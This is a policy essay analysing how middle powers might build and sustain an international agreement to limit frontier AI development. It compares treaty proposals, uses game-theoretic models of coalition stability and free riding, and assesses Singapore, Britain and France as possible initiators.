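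The claim about talent is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or currently work in, countries other than the United States and China. The 100 are the people with the most citations under the label "machine learning" on Google Scholar. A French researcher who has lived in California for twenty years counts towards the 87, so the figure measures how many people might conceivably move rather than how many would. It is also less striking than it sounds, since about 79 per cent of the world's population lives outside the United States and China.

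Citations also build up over decades, and engineers who know how to run a very large training run today may have published little. Higher spending in 2026 doesn't refute the figure of 87, but it makes the figure harder to act on, because the American companies can offer researchers more money and far more computing power. The blueprint's public mission and shared control are meant to attract people who dislike the secrecy of private laboratories. They might bring in some leading scientists, but no one knows whether they would bring in enough.

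A cheaper alternative is to use open-weight models, which the blueprint rejects partly because they lag more than six months behind closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute has since found that two recent Chinese open-weight models match the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, a narrower gap than in 2025. But progress has also sped up. At the doubling rate METR measured, closed models with a lead of four to seven months can handle tasks two to four times as long. The blueprint's deeper objection also stands, because security agencies could stop the release of weights once models became dangerous enough.

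The partnership could pass all three tests as a club. Members would owe contributions, auditors could check them, and a state that didn't pay could lose its licence. But none of those duties would limit what AI systems anyone trains. The blueprint includes a call for responsible development but no capability level at which the partners would stop.

A third developer could therefore make the race worse. In the trust dilemma described earlier, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 1/9. With two rivals, both have to hold back. If each does so independently with probability p, and the payoffs stay the same, restraint is worth 10p² and racing is worth 1 + p², so p has to exceed 1/3, three times the threshold with one rival.

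If a partnership could prove that it would stop whenever the others did, the threshold would stay at 1/9. Abecassis and colleagues also expect the partnership to compete for researchers by being more careful than private companies, and so to raise standards elsewhere. Katzke and Futerman's account gives reason to doubt this, because it attributes the dangers to the race itself rather than to the competitors' character. The blueprint is designed to work without either leader and could give its members a model that Washington cannot switch off, but it is incomplete as a safety measure until the partners also agree when to stop.

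### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out aims, principles and procedures and leaves hard commitments to later agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention is the best-known example. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian institute, proposes one for AI. The convention would cover the benefits of AI, its global risks and who should decide about them. States could sign a protocol on one subject without waiting for agreement on the rest.

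They would begin with a protocol on public safety that sorts AI systems into four tiers by the risk of a global catastrophe:

| Risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common rules |
| Manageable | Developers and users need a national licence that meets common standards |
| Tolerable | Only an international joint laboratory may develop or run the system |
| Unacceptable | Nobody may develop it until better safeguards exist |

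Under the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues, politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would estimate how much risk an AI system poses. Nuclear regulation offers a precedent, since regulators typically require the chance of severe damage to a reactor core to be below 1 in 10,000 a year. Where scientists disagree, the rules would follow the more cautious estimates. If the limit were 1 in 10,000 and estimates for a new AI model ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the model would fail. Cass-Beggs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably.

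The joint laboratory is meant to remove the pressure to cut corners on safety. A single, shared developer would build the systems that are too risky for competing companies to build, and would also do safety research. If AI turned out to be easy to control, others could do most of the laboratory's work. If AI advanced quickly and nobody knew how to control it, even the laboratory would have to avoid training the largest models it could.

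On paper, the protocol does well on the three tests. States would have to prevent unacceptable systems anywhere under their control and admit inspectors. An agency would monitor the states with advice from a scientific commission, an adjudicator would hear disputes, and a political council could impose sanctions. Without its protocols, the convention would be binding but require very little. Cass-Beggs and colleagues leave open how to verify and enforce the limits and how to persuade states to accept them, so future negotiators would have to decide whether a breach would have serious consequences.

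This form of agreement has been slow in the past. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with emissions targets, agreed at Kyoto in 1997, did not take effect until 2005. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a much faster process and would let a core group of states adopt the safety protocol before other states do.

The tiers apply to using a system as well as developing it. If neither leader belonged to that core group, a company in Toronto or Seoul could not legally run an American model in the "tolerable" tier, while its competitors in Texas could use it freely. The members could still protect themselves from some kinds of misuse and create a common licence that foreign developers might want. But the joint laboratory would no longer be the only developer of such systems, and it would have the drawbacks of the Oxford partnership.

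### An agreement that middle powers would start

The agreement that Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed is meant for this situation. It aims to stop everyone, including the superpowers, from developing ASI. It would work alongside a separate inspection system, and its main purpose would be to put countries that stay outside that system at a disadvantage.

Members of the agreement would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous AI research outside the inspection system, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would tie each step to a defined red line, and all members would act at once. A government considering a forbidden project would know the penalties in advance, and it couldn't retaliate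 against one member without facing the rest.

As a last resort, members would recognise extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, and claim a right to use force against it in self-defence. The legal basis for this claim is weak. The UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is hard to fit under even that wider reading. A treaty also binds only its parties, so the United States and China would not have to accept the members' definition. The threat of force would also be hard to believe, for the reasons Conjecture itself gives for doubting a British or French nuclear threat against a superpower's AI project.

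The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. Until then, a state could sign without starting a trade war on its own, which makes signing early much less dangerous.

The EU and India would be enough. On recent IMF figures, the EU produces about 18 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and India about 3.5 per cent, or 21.5 per cent together. According to UN estimates, India has about 17.8 per cent of the world's people and the EU 5.5 per cent, or 23.3 per cent together. The margin on output is thin. If EU members joined individually and France stayed out, their combined share of output with India would drop below 19 per cent.

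India would be very hard to replace. The EU, Japan, Britain, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have about 30 per cent of world output but only 9 per cent of world population. They could reach 20 per cent of population without India by adding Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, but any three of those four would not be enough. An agreement that rich democracies could negotiate among themselves in a year would depend on India or on several governments with other priorities.

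The threshold also measures the wrong thing if the aim is leverage over AI. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only when its members included industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, so its threshold reflected how much they contributed to the problem. An equivalent for AI would be computing power, but the two leaders have about 90 per cent of it, so no coalition without them could get past about 10 per cent. Middle powers can meet a threshold based on output and population. However, the EU and India could then trigger the agreement without Taiwan or South Korea, whose chips matter far more to an American developer than most of the trade the EU and India would cut off. A better rule might add a condition about the supply chain.

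Of the forms that middle powers could start alone, this one comes closest to passing the three tests. The duties are binding and a breach has extremely serious consequences, at least on paper. Checking is harder, because members cannot send inspectors into a country that hasn't joined. They would have to rely on intelligence, satellite images and whistleblowers to learn when a leader had crossed a red line.

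Without either superpower, the agreement could make racing less attractive and give members a common plan for a crisis, but it could not force the superpowers to stop. Conjecture and ControlAI accept that a superpower that believed ASI was within reach might tolerate total isolation for a while in exchange for total victory. They hope to apply pressure earlier, when it would be easier. As membership grew, staying out would do more harm to a superpower, until each could hurt the other by joining first. Throughout, members would be restricting their own access to the world's best AI, and it is unclear whether they would hold together under that strain.

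In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Much milder penalties would be enough if every government believed this, but the harsh ones are meant for governments that don't, or that expect to keep control of such AI.

### An agreement that the leaders would start

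Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) instead propose an agreement in which the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that could later admit others. They expect nearly every other state to join a coalition that includes both leading countries, and would use sanctions against the rest where necessary.

The agreement would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a hundredth of the Californian threshold for frontier developers, and require approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup>. Developers have already published the weights of models trained with four or five times the 10<sup>24</sup> limit. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Members would also ban research into better training methods, because such methods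 could let ever smaller clusters produce the same model. Inspectors would interview researchers, of whom only thousands or tens of thousands have the necessary skills.

The council would keep these rules, possibly for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving the problem of controlling AI. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a less drastic plan that also relies on the two leaders. Under this "verified slowdown", companies in several countries would keep developing AI but spread the work over perhaps a decade.

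| | Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Conjecture and ControlAI | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | A core group | States with 20% of world output and population | The United States and China |
| Binding duty | License or ban AI according to its risk | Restrict AI trade with outsiders and punish dangerous research | Stop large training runs and research towards ASI |
| Who checks | An international agency | A separate inspection system | Inspectors and national intelligence agencies |
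| Cost of a breach | Sanctions set by a council | Rising economic penalties, then claimed self-defence | Sanctions, then disruption of the project |

The two strictest designs overlap. Conjecture and ControlAI's agreement would push states to join an inspection system, for which they suggest using the central articles of the MIRI agreement. Both designs also rely on force as the final means of enforcement. MIRI's *Summary* says that if other methods fail, states may carry out narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing ASI. This threat is more credible from the United States and China acting together against a third country than from middle powers acting against either of them.

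The MIRI agreement would do almost nothing to slow AI development if neither the United States nor China joined, because nearly all the training runs it bans take place in those two countries. Middle powers could still adopt parts of it. They could register their own chips, practise inspections on each other's data centres and show that computing power can be checked without exposing commercial secrets. The United States and China are suspicious of each other, and might accept these methods more easily if they had already been shown to work.

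Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody else did, the next closest developer, most likely in a middle power such as South Korea or France, would probably catch up within a couple of years. Early restraint by middle powers is therefore more valuable than it first appears, because limits they had already accepted would remove this risk before the United States and China had to worry about it. A successful Oxford partnership without such limits would increase the risk.

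## Whether a coalition of middle powers would hold together

If a few middle powers accepted limits on AI early, every other state would be safer, including those that accepted no limits. Each government therefore has a reason to let others go first, and a member has a reason to leave once the rest are committed. A coalition that overcame both problems would still have to withstand pressure from the United States or China.

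### Free riding and stable coalitions

Economists have studied the same problem in environmental treaties. A treaty that protects the climate or the ozone layer also benefits states that don't join, and no higher authority can make them join. Scott Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) treats such a treaty as a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each state does better by not acting, whatever the others do.

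A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider gains by joining (external stability). *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains how a treaty can meet the first condition without a court or police force. Members contribute more as the coalition grows and less when a state leaves, so a state that leaves loses some of the benefit of the others' contributions.

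Suppose ten states can each take one action, such as limiting AI training. A state that acts loses 3.5 units, and its action gives each of the ten states, itself included, 1 unit. No state will act alone, because it would lose 3.5 to gain 1. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 3.5, which leaves it 6.5 better off.

If some of the ten form a coalition and decide together whether to act, acting makes sense for them only if the benefits they give one another outweigh what they give up by acting. This takes at least four members.

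| Members acting | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0, because the other three stop |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | (none) | 9 |

If a state left a coalition of four, the other three would stop acting and it would get nothing instead of 0.5. In a coalition of five, a state could leave and get 4 instead of 1.5, because the other four would carry on. For the same reason, an outsider would rather not join a coalition of four. Four is therefore the only size at which the coalition both acts and holds together, but each member gets only 0.5 of the 6.5 it could have had.

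In general, the stable size of a coalition is the smallest whole number greater than the cost of acting divided by the benefit to each state, according to *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), Ruhr University Bochum's lecture slides on a later paper by Barrett. Here, 3.5 divided by 1 gives a stable size of four. The slides add that members would rather be outsiders, as the table shows.

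Under this rule, if the action cost 9.5 instead of 3.5, all ten states would have to take part and none would leave, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett finds more generally that the larger the total gains from cooperation, the fewer states can sustain it in full. An analysis by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization concludes that treaties with many members seldom require them to do much more than they would have done anyway.

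Real treaties have more members than the theory predicts. Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* reports that the average environmental agreement has 25 members, and that more than three-quarters have over five. Many of these agreements may require little, but Harstad shows that a demanding one could also grow large if it limits emissions without fixing how much each member invests in green technology. When an expected member stays out, the others sign only a short-term agreement while they wait for it. Short-term agreements discourage investment, because a country with more green technology will have to cut emissions more in the next round. A state that stays out therefore does some harm to itself as well as to everyone else.

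Middle powers could try the same device by renewing short agreements until an important state joined. This would put pressure on that state only if it wanted the others to invest in something, such as better inspection methods.

### Penalties on outsiders

A more direct remedy is to penalize states that stay out. In the example, an outsider facing a coalition of four or more gains 2.5 by not joining, because it avoids the cost of 3.5 and loses only the benefit of 1 from its own action. Any penalty above 2.5 therefore makes joining worthwhile, and if members can keep up such a penalty, all ten states will take part.

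Members have to impose the penalty themselves, though, and a small coalition may be too weak to do so. If each member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on an outsider, for instance through tariffs, the penalties from five members only cancel the gain from staying out. Once there are six members, every remaining outsider wants to join. Below this tipping point, the coalition shrinks back towards four.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) shows that retaliation by outsiders raises the tipping point. If each member and each outsider do 0.5 units of damage to each other, a state gains by joining only when at least eight of the other nine are already members. Retaliation can also make the scheme fail even though every state would prefer it to succeed, because a government unsure what others will do is safer staying out.

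In an experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, German students played a game for money in groups of five. The players first voted on whether to penalize those who did not contribute to a common good. Under one rule, a single vote was enough to introduce the penalties. Under the other, penalties began only if the number of players voting for them reached the tipping point, and those players then had to contribute.

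The difference was clearest when the tipping point was four players out of five. All 20 groups that needed only one vote for penalties tried them, but fewer than half cooperated. When penalties needed four votes, three-quarters of the groups tried them, and those groups cooperated.

These results support an agreement that takes effect only above a minimum membership, as Conjecture and ControlAI propose. They don't show that 20 per cent of world output and population is the right minimum, because nobody has worked out where the tipping point for an AI agreement lies. The students also had equal payoffs and faced no superpower that wanted them to vote no.

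### How the Montreal Protocol did it

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country has joined it. It bans members from trading those chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that the threat of this ban was enough, so members never had to impose it.

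A threat to cut off trade is often hard to believe, since carrying it out also hurts the country that made it. Barrett attributes the credibility of the Montreal Protocol's trade ban to leakage. If members had cut their own production but kept trading freely, factories outside the treaty would have taken over the business and the chemicals would still have reached the atmosphere, so members had their own reason to carry out the threat.

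The same threat of trade restrictions also helped to keep members compliant. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett, 2000) reports that when Russia warned that it would not comply, the other members hinted that they would restrict trade with it, and this worked. Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter states from leaving will also deter them from cheating, because the worst a cheating state can do is behave as if it had left.

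The treaty was also negotiated under unusually favorable conditions. Ozone loss threatened every country with more deaths from skin cancer, and substitutes for the chemicals that caused it were fairly cheap. The companies that made the old chemicals were the best placed to sell the new ones. Rich members paid developing countries' compliance costs, and had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett thinks these payments made it fair to threaten poorer countries with sanctions.

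Most importantly, the treaty could take effect only once its members accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, so it needed the major users from the start.

The Kyoto Protocol on climate change did not penalise countries for staying out, and the United States stayed out. Its penalty for members was weak. A country that exceeded its limit had to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30 per cent, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to take part. Canada ratified the protocol, but in 2005 its emissions were 30 per cent above its target.

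### Where AI differs

Members of the Montreal Protocol protected the ozone layer mainly by changing their own behavior. Middle powers train few frontier models, so most of the benefit of their restraint depends on whether it changes what happens in the United States and China.

This makes a coalition harder to sustain. Suppose an action by one of the ten states is worth 1 to each of them if the leading powers respond and nothing if they don't. If the chance of a response is 50 per cent, the action is worth 0.5 on average. The stable size then rises from four members to eight, and each member still gains only 0.5. If the chance is below 35 per cent, the states would lose even if all ten acted together.

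Setting a good example has a poor record of getting other countries to follow. In 1992 the European Community offered to introduce a carbon tax if other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the tax. At Kyoto it offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent on the same condition, was refused again, and settled for 8 per cent. Barrett cites both cases as reasons to doubt such offers. Neither offer carried a penalty for refusing, so they are weaker evidence against a coalition with leverage.

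Leverage could also help the coalition hold together. Suppose the leading powers would respond only to a coalition that included six particular states, such as those that supply chip-making machines, memory and processors, and that each of the six would then receive 6. Each would gain 2.5 after paying its costs. If one of them left, the response would end and it would get nothing, so none of the six could free ride. But a leading power could break the coalition by winning over only one of them.

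The threat of sanctions would also be less credible. A ban on American AI services would protect few companies in Canada or Japan, and it would deprive users there of the best models. MIRI defends such bans by arguing, much as in the case of leakage, that developers outside an agreement could otherwise save money on safety and undercut those inside it. That argument suits MIRI's own proposal, because the United States and China would be members with large AI companies to protect, whereas a coalition of middle powers would be shutting out its main suppliers.

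MIRI also points out that members have to monitor every country that stays outside. This burden is greatest at the beginning, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work, and it falls hardest on small countries with little intelligence capacity. MIRI expects the United States and China to do much of this early monitoring. Without them, the first members would have to do most of it themselves, at the stage when they could achieve the least.

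Some duties would avoid these problems because a state gains from carrying them out even if it acts alone. In the example, a state would take any action that cost it less than 1, whatever the others did. Testing models before hospitals adopt them might be one such duty, since much of the benefit goes to the country that does the testing. An agreement on such duties should be stable, but it would restrict little of what the leading developers do.

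### What middle powers have agreed so far

Middle powers often cooperate on technology without either leading AI power. The Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* calls this kind of pragmatic cooperation "workarounding" and counts 186 instances between 2020 and July 2025. Just over half covered more than one sector, and 42 per cent covered three or more, such as trade, energy and cybersecurity.

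The count comes from a database covering 24 "tech middle powers" and 32 partner countries. It includes only agreements that involve at least two of the 24. It excludes any that involve the United States or China, and any between the EU and only one of the 24. The researchers found the agreements through targeted internet searches between May and July 2025.

This method is better suited to a broad picture than to precise measurement. Internet searches find what governments publicise, and recent announcements are easier to find than old ones, which may exaggerate the rapid growth the Institute reports. The researchers also counted a vague memorandum the same as a detailed contract. They recorded how formal each agreement was, but the Institute's brief does not give totals by formality, so readers cannot tell how many of the 186 agreements are binding.

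Most of the Institute's examples are deals from which each party expects to profit. France and the Emirates plan a large AI data-centre campus in France, and Saudi Arabia is buying Turkish drones and will build some of them at home. The nearest thing to common rules is an interim agreement on electronic commerce, which 17 of the 24 signed at a World Trade Organization meeting in March 2026. China also signed it.

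Cooperation like this is easier to sustain than cooperation on safety. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a country hurt by a broken promise can withdraw its own concessions from the offender. The Emirates could stop paying if France stopped building data centres, but if France stopped limiting AI training, the others could not make only France less safe. The database shows that middle powers can make agreements without a superpower, but it contains no evidence that they would make sacrifices for a benefit that outsiders share.

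Domestic law might be a better sign of willingness to accept burdensome duties. In their August 2026 study of general-purpose AI rules in twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues examined individual provisions on assessing serious risks, testing models, prohibiting certain uses or abilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these subjects, and eleven covered all four.

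Few of the provisions have much force. Only 22 per cent are in binding law, and three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the official testing bodies has the power to act on its findings. The prohibitions address how people use AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do.

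The theory of free riding predicts this result, so the result doesn't settle what governments would accept together. A state that made strict rules alone would risk losing access to foreign models, while other countries would get much of any gain in safety. The same state might accept those rules if nine others did too. The study also counts provisions, and one strict duty can matter more than a dozen weak ones.

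Schwab and colleagues find more ambition in some places than the totals suggest. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the sample's most demanding duties for AI providers, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several G7 members. The EU has gone furthest with its AI Act, though enforcement has been delayed. If the test is readiness to make sacrifices, the EU has passed part of it on paper, but the other nineteen in the sample have not yet done so for model evaluation.

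### Whether the leading powers could pick members off

Even governments willing to take on the duties might not be willing to defy Washington or Beijing. In the original example, each member of the stable coalition of four is only 0.5 better off than it would be without the coalition. If a leading power can penalize each member by more than 0.5 for staying, all of them do better by leaving. It only needs to drive out one member, because the other three then stop acting.

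*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, by Conjecture and ControlAI, relies on joint penalties to spread any retaliation across the whole coalition. Critics reply that a superpower can choose which members to retaliate against. The United States could threaten tariffs against one member, question its defence commitment to another and offer a third better access to frontier models.

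A favourable offer from Washington to a single member may be the hardest move for a coalition to answer. Members can promise to respond together if Washington punishes one of them, but that promise would hardly cover an offer that benefits one of them. During the June 2026 cut-off, Britain asked for an exemption for itself. It had not promised to act with others, but the request shows how readily an ally looks for a separate deal.

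The proposal acknowledges that its first version did not deal with this danger, and suggests very heavy penalties for members that defect. The example shows how such penalties would help and where they would fail. Suppose all ten states are members, and each remaining member can impose a penalty of 0.5 on a state that leaves. The last column gives the pressure or reward that would cancel a member's reason to stay, so a leading power would have to threaten or offer slightly more to make it leave.

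| Members before one leaves | Penalty on the state that leaves | Pressure or reward that cancels its reason to stay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0 |

The first member takes the most pressure to detach, 2, because it would face a penalty of 4.5 and gain 2.5 by no longer acting. Each departure leaves fewer states to punish the next one. After four departures, the penalty equals the gain from leaving, so very slight pressure would detach a fifth member. A sixth would then leave without any pressure, because the other four could impose a penalty of only 2, less than the 2.5 it would gain. The remaining four would be stable even without penalties.

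A large penalty for leaving would slow this down, but the remaining members would have to be willing to impose it. Barrett notes that harsher punishments do more harm to the countries imposing them, and so are less credible. A deposit that members pay on joining and lose on leaving would be more credible, because nobody would have to give up trade to collect it. In the table, a deposit of 2 would add 2 to every figure in the last column.

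Harsh terms for leaving can also discourage states from joining. A government that expected American pressure would know when it signed that it could be punished by the United States for staying or by the coalition for leaving. Barrett warns that when negotiators add penalties to a treaty, states may weaken the treaty's obligations to avoid ever facing those penalties. Under MIRI's demanding terms, a state that withdraws has 12 months to help put its AI chip clusters out of use, and other members could still act against it if it then raced towards ASI. Those terms are more credible with the backing of the United States and China.

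The middle-power proposal relies more on conviction than on punishment. It argues that a bribe would have little effect on leaders who believed that even the best outcome of ASI would end their country's independence. The example supports this argument, because the temptation to leave is the cost of acting minus the benefit a state expects from its own action. If governments valued each action at 2 instead of 1, the temptation would fall from 2.5 to 1.5, and at any value above 3.5 it would disappear. Leaders would also have to believe that the coalition could change what happens in the United States and China. A government could be terrified of ASI and still see no point in making sacrifices for an agreement that didn't restrain American and Chinese developers.

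## What makes a middle power a credible initiator

Even if several governments are frightened enough of ASI to act, one of them has to propose an agreement, convene the talks and be the first to accept the duties. This initiator is credible if the others have good reason to believe that it means what it says and isn't seeking an advantage over them.

A government can pass only one of these tests. France might sincerely want a ban on training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and keep to it for decades, but American officials could still object that the ban would stop OpenAI and Anthropic immediately while leaving Mistral room to grow.

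A credible state can still lack leverage. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a closed meeting in Ottawa in June 2026. A policy adviser there said that "nothing would happen" if Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, because Canada had too little to bargain with.

### Five sources of credibility

A state with little chance of winning the AI race is unlikely to propose a pause as a way to win it. This makes a state that is far behind a more credible initiator than one that is slightly behind. South Korea and France, where MIRI thinks the next closest developers are likely to be, could gain a lot from a pause that stopped only the leaders.

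Working relations with both leading AI powers matter because each must be willing to attend the talks and must trust the host not to pass its secrets to the other. Few middle powers meet this condition. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, puts European countries, Australia, Canada and Japan at the centre of any safety coalition, but notes that most run critical infrastructure on American technology. He thinks their alliances and their deep mistrust of Beijing will lead them to work with Silicon Valley first.

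Technical competence allows an initiator to write rules that inspectors can check. If the initiator lacks it, other states may believe it is honest but doubt that it would notice a breach.

A diplomatic record shows how a government behaved when its earlier promises became hard to keep. It takes decades to build, and a change of government can make it a poor guide to how the country will act in future.

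The last source of credibility is a costly signal, an action that a state would be unlikely to take if it were insincere. The main example is a state binding itself before others do. A government can do this within a year or two, but it can do little to change its size or history.

### Why a costly promise carries information

Suppose other governments think an initiator is equally likely to be sincere or to be an opportunist that wants prestige and will drop the agreement when that suits it. Being believed is worth 10 to a sincere state and 4 to an opportunist. Giving a speech in favour of restraint doesn't reduce either payoff, so both kinds of state would give one. Other governments should therefore still put the chance of sincerity at 50 per cent after hearing it.

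Now suppose the initiator opens its largest data centres to foreign inspectors before any other state has to, which reduces its payoff by 6. A sincere state would still gain 4, but an opportunist would lose 2 and so would find a reason not to open them. Other governments can therefore conclude that an initiator that opens its data centres is sincere.

Governments miscalculate, so the inference is weaker in practice. If one opportunist in five opened its data centres anyway, a state that opened them would have about an 83 per cent chance of being sincere (0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2)).

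The cost also has to be in the right range. If inspections cost 3, both kinds of state would accept them and nobody would learn anything. If they cost 12, neither would accept them. Inspections are a good signal because they cost more for a state with something to hide. Spending on AI testing is a weaker signal because it protects the country's own hospitals and banks, so an opportunist might spend just as much.

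### The objection that weak states have nothing to give up

A state with a poor chance of winning the AI race looks disinterested, but its restraint is a poor signal because it gives up so little. Ireland, for example, would lose almost nothing by promising never to train a frontier model, so the promise would be little evidence of its intentions.

The objection is right about restraint, but anyone can count Ireland's data centres and see that it can't win the AI race. Its position is evidence that it isn't secretly trying to get ahead, though it could still have other motives. A state without a frontier developer might want to slow foreign ones to protect its workers, or it might enjoy hosting a summit and lose interest when it has to start paying.

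To show that it would follow through, a state has to risk something it has. It could refuse to let its companies use models that have not passed common tests, pay into an inspection fund, or turn down a special deal with an American developer. For a close ally of the United States, risking privileged access to the best models may be the clearest evidence of commitment. No middle power appears to have taken that risk for a safety agreement.

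How much the objection matters depends on whom the initiator is trying to convince. The United States and China would care whether an Irish chairman wrote fair rules and kept their secrets, but they have little reason to care whether Ireland trains models. Impartiality and competence therefore matter more to them than sacrifice. Other middle powers would have to share the burdens of an early agreement with the initiator, so they have good reason to ask for proof that it would bear its share.

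### Singapore

In April 2025 the Singapore government brought together AI researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of shared priorities for safety research. It covers how to assess the risks of AI systems, how to build systems that are trustworthy from the start, and how to control them once they are in use. It also identifies work that competitors could share because all would benefit.

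Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped organise the meeting, said at the time that Singapore gets on with both East and West, and that it knows others will build AGI, so it wants them to talk to each other. These two points nearly summarise the case for middle-power initiators.

The Singapore Consensus is good evidence that Singapore can convene the right people, but weak evidence that it could get their governments to accept a limit. The participants came as researchers, the document binds nobody, and American and Chinese scientists already worked together a great deal.

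Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, describes the country's role modestly. At a discussion in New Delhi in February 2026, summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), she said that small states cannot dictate rules for AI systems built elsewhere but can turn scientific findings into workable policy. She compared this to aviation, where authorities set the distance between aircraft on a runway only after long research and simulation. She also said that Singapore was preparing a second edition of the Consensus.

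As a trading hub, Singapore does have something to give up. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips subject to American export controls. If Singapore published a register of the AI chips that pass through its port, it would probably lose some business, and buyers on both sides of the US-China rivalry would be affected. Other governments would learn more about Singapore's commitment from this than from another conference.

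### Britain

Britain has the strongest public testing body of any middle power, the AI Security Institute, and will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use the presidency to seek a global agreement on AI, and presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

He gave more detail on 30 November. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact:

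- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The institute will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. He also had it publish a letter briefing him on the dangers. In it, the institute wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and found no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Few other governments could have reached that judgement from their own tests.

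The G20 also includes both leading AI powers, unlike the network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates. But the group works by consensus, so either power could block a compact, and members can stay away, as the United States did from the 2025 summit in South Africa.

Britain is closer to the United States than to China, the other leader in AI. *Collaborative AI Governance*, a 2024 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, calls Britain and Canada trusted partners and lists membership of NATO and the Five Eyes among the things they share. Through the Five Eyes, both countries share intelligence with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This would do little to reassure a Chinese official, because a British inspector in a Chinese data centre would work for a government that passes intelligence to the United States.

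Britain's closeness to the United States has not guaranteed it early access to new American models, which its AI institute lost for 17 days. Britain's competence depends partly on American goodwill, while China has reason to distrust Britain.

So far Britain has not bound itself first. Alongside the compact, Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI and pointed to £500 million for testing frontier models, cyber-defences and protecting public services. His government also plans a bill to toughen cyber-security rules. These measures are useful to Britain whether or not other countries follow, so they are little evidence of its readiness to make sacrifices. Lending out the institute's staff is a slightly better signal, because there are not many of them.

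A much better signal of Britain's commitment would be a law that applied the guardrails to every AI laboratory in the country before the G20 had agreed to them. The law would be convincing because Britain would be accepting the risk that Google DeepMind would respond by moving work to California.

### France, Canada and the Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states as signers (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The list stayed open to new signers, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.

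The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the meeting, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak.

The text supports that criticism. Developers promise to disclose what their models can do and to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Everyone promises to share warnings of serious incidents, but the signers agree only to explore whether this needs a new mechanism. There are no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

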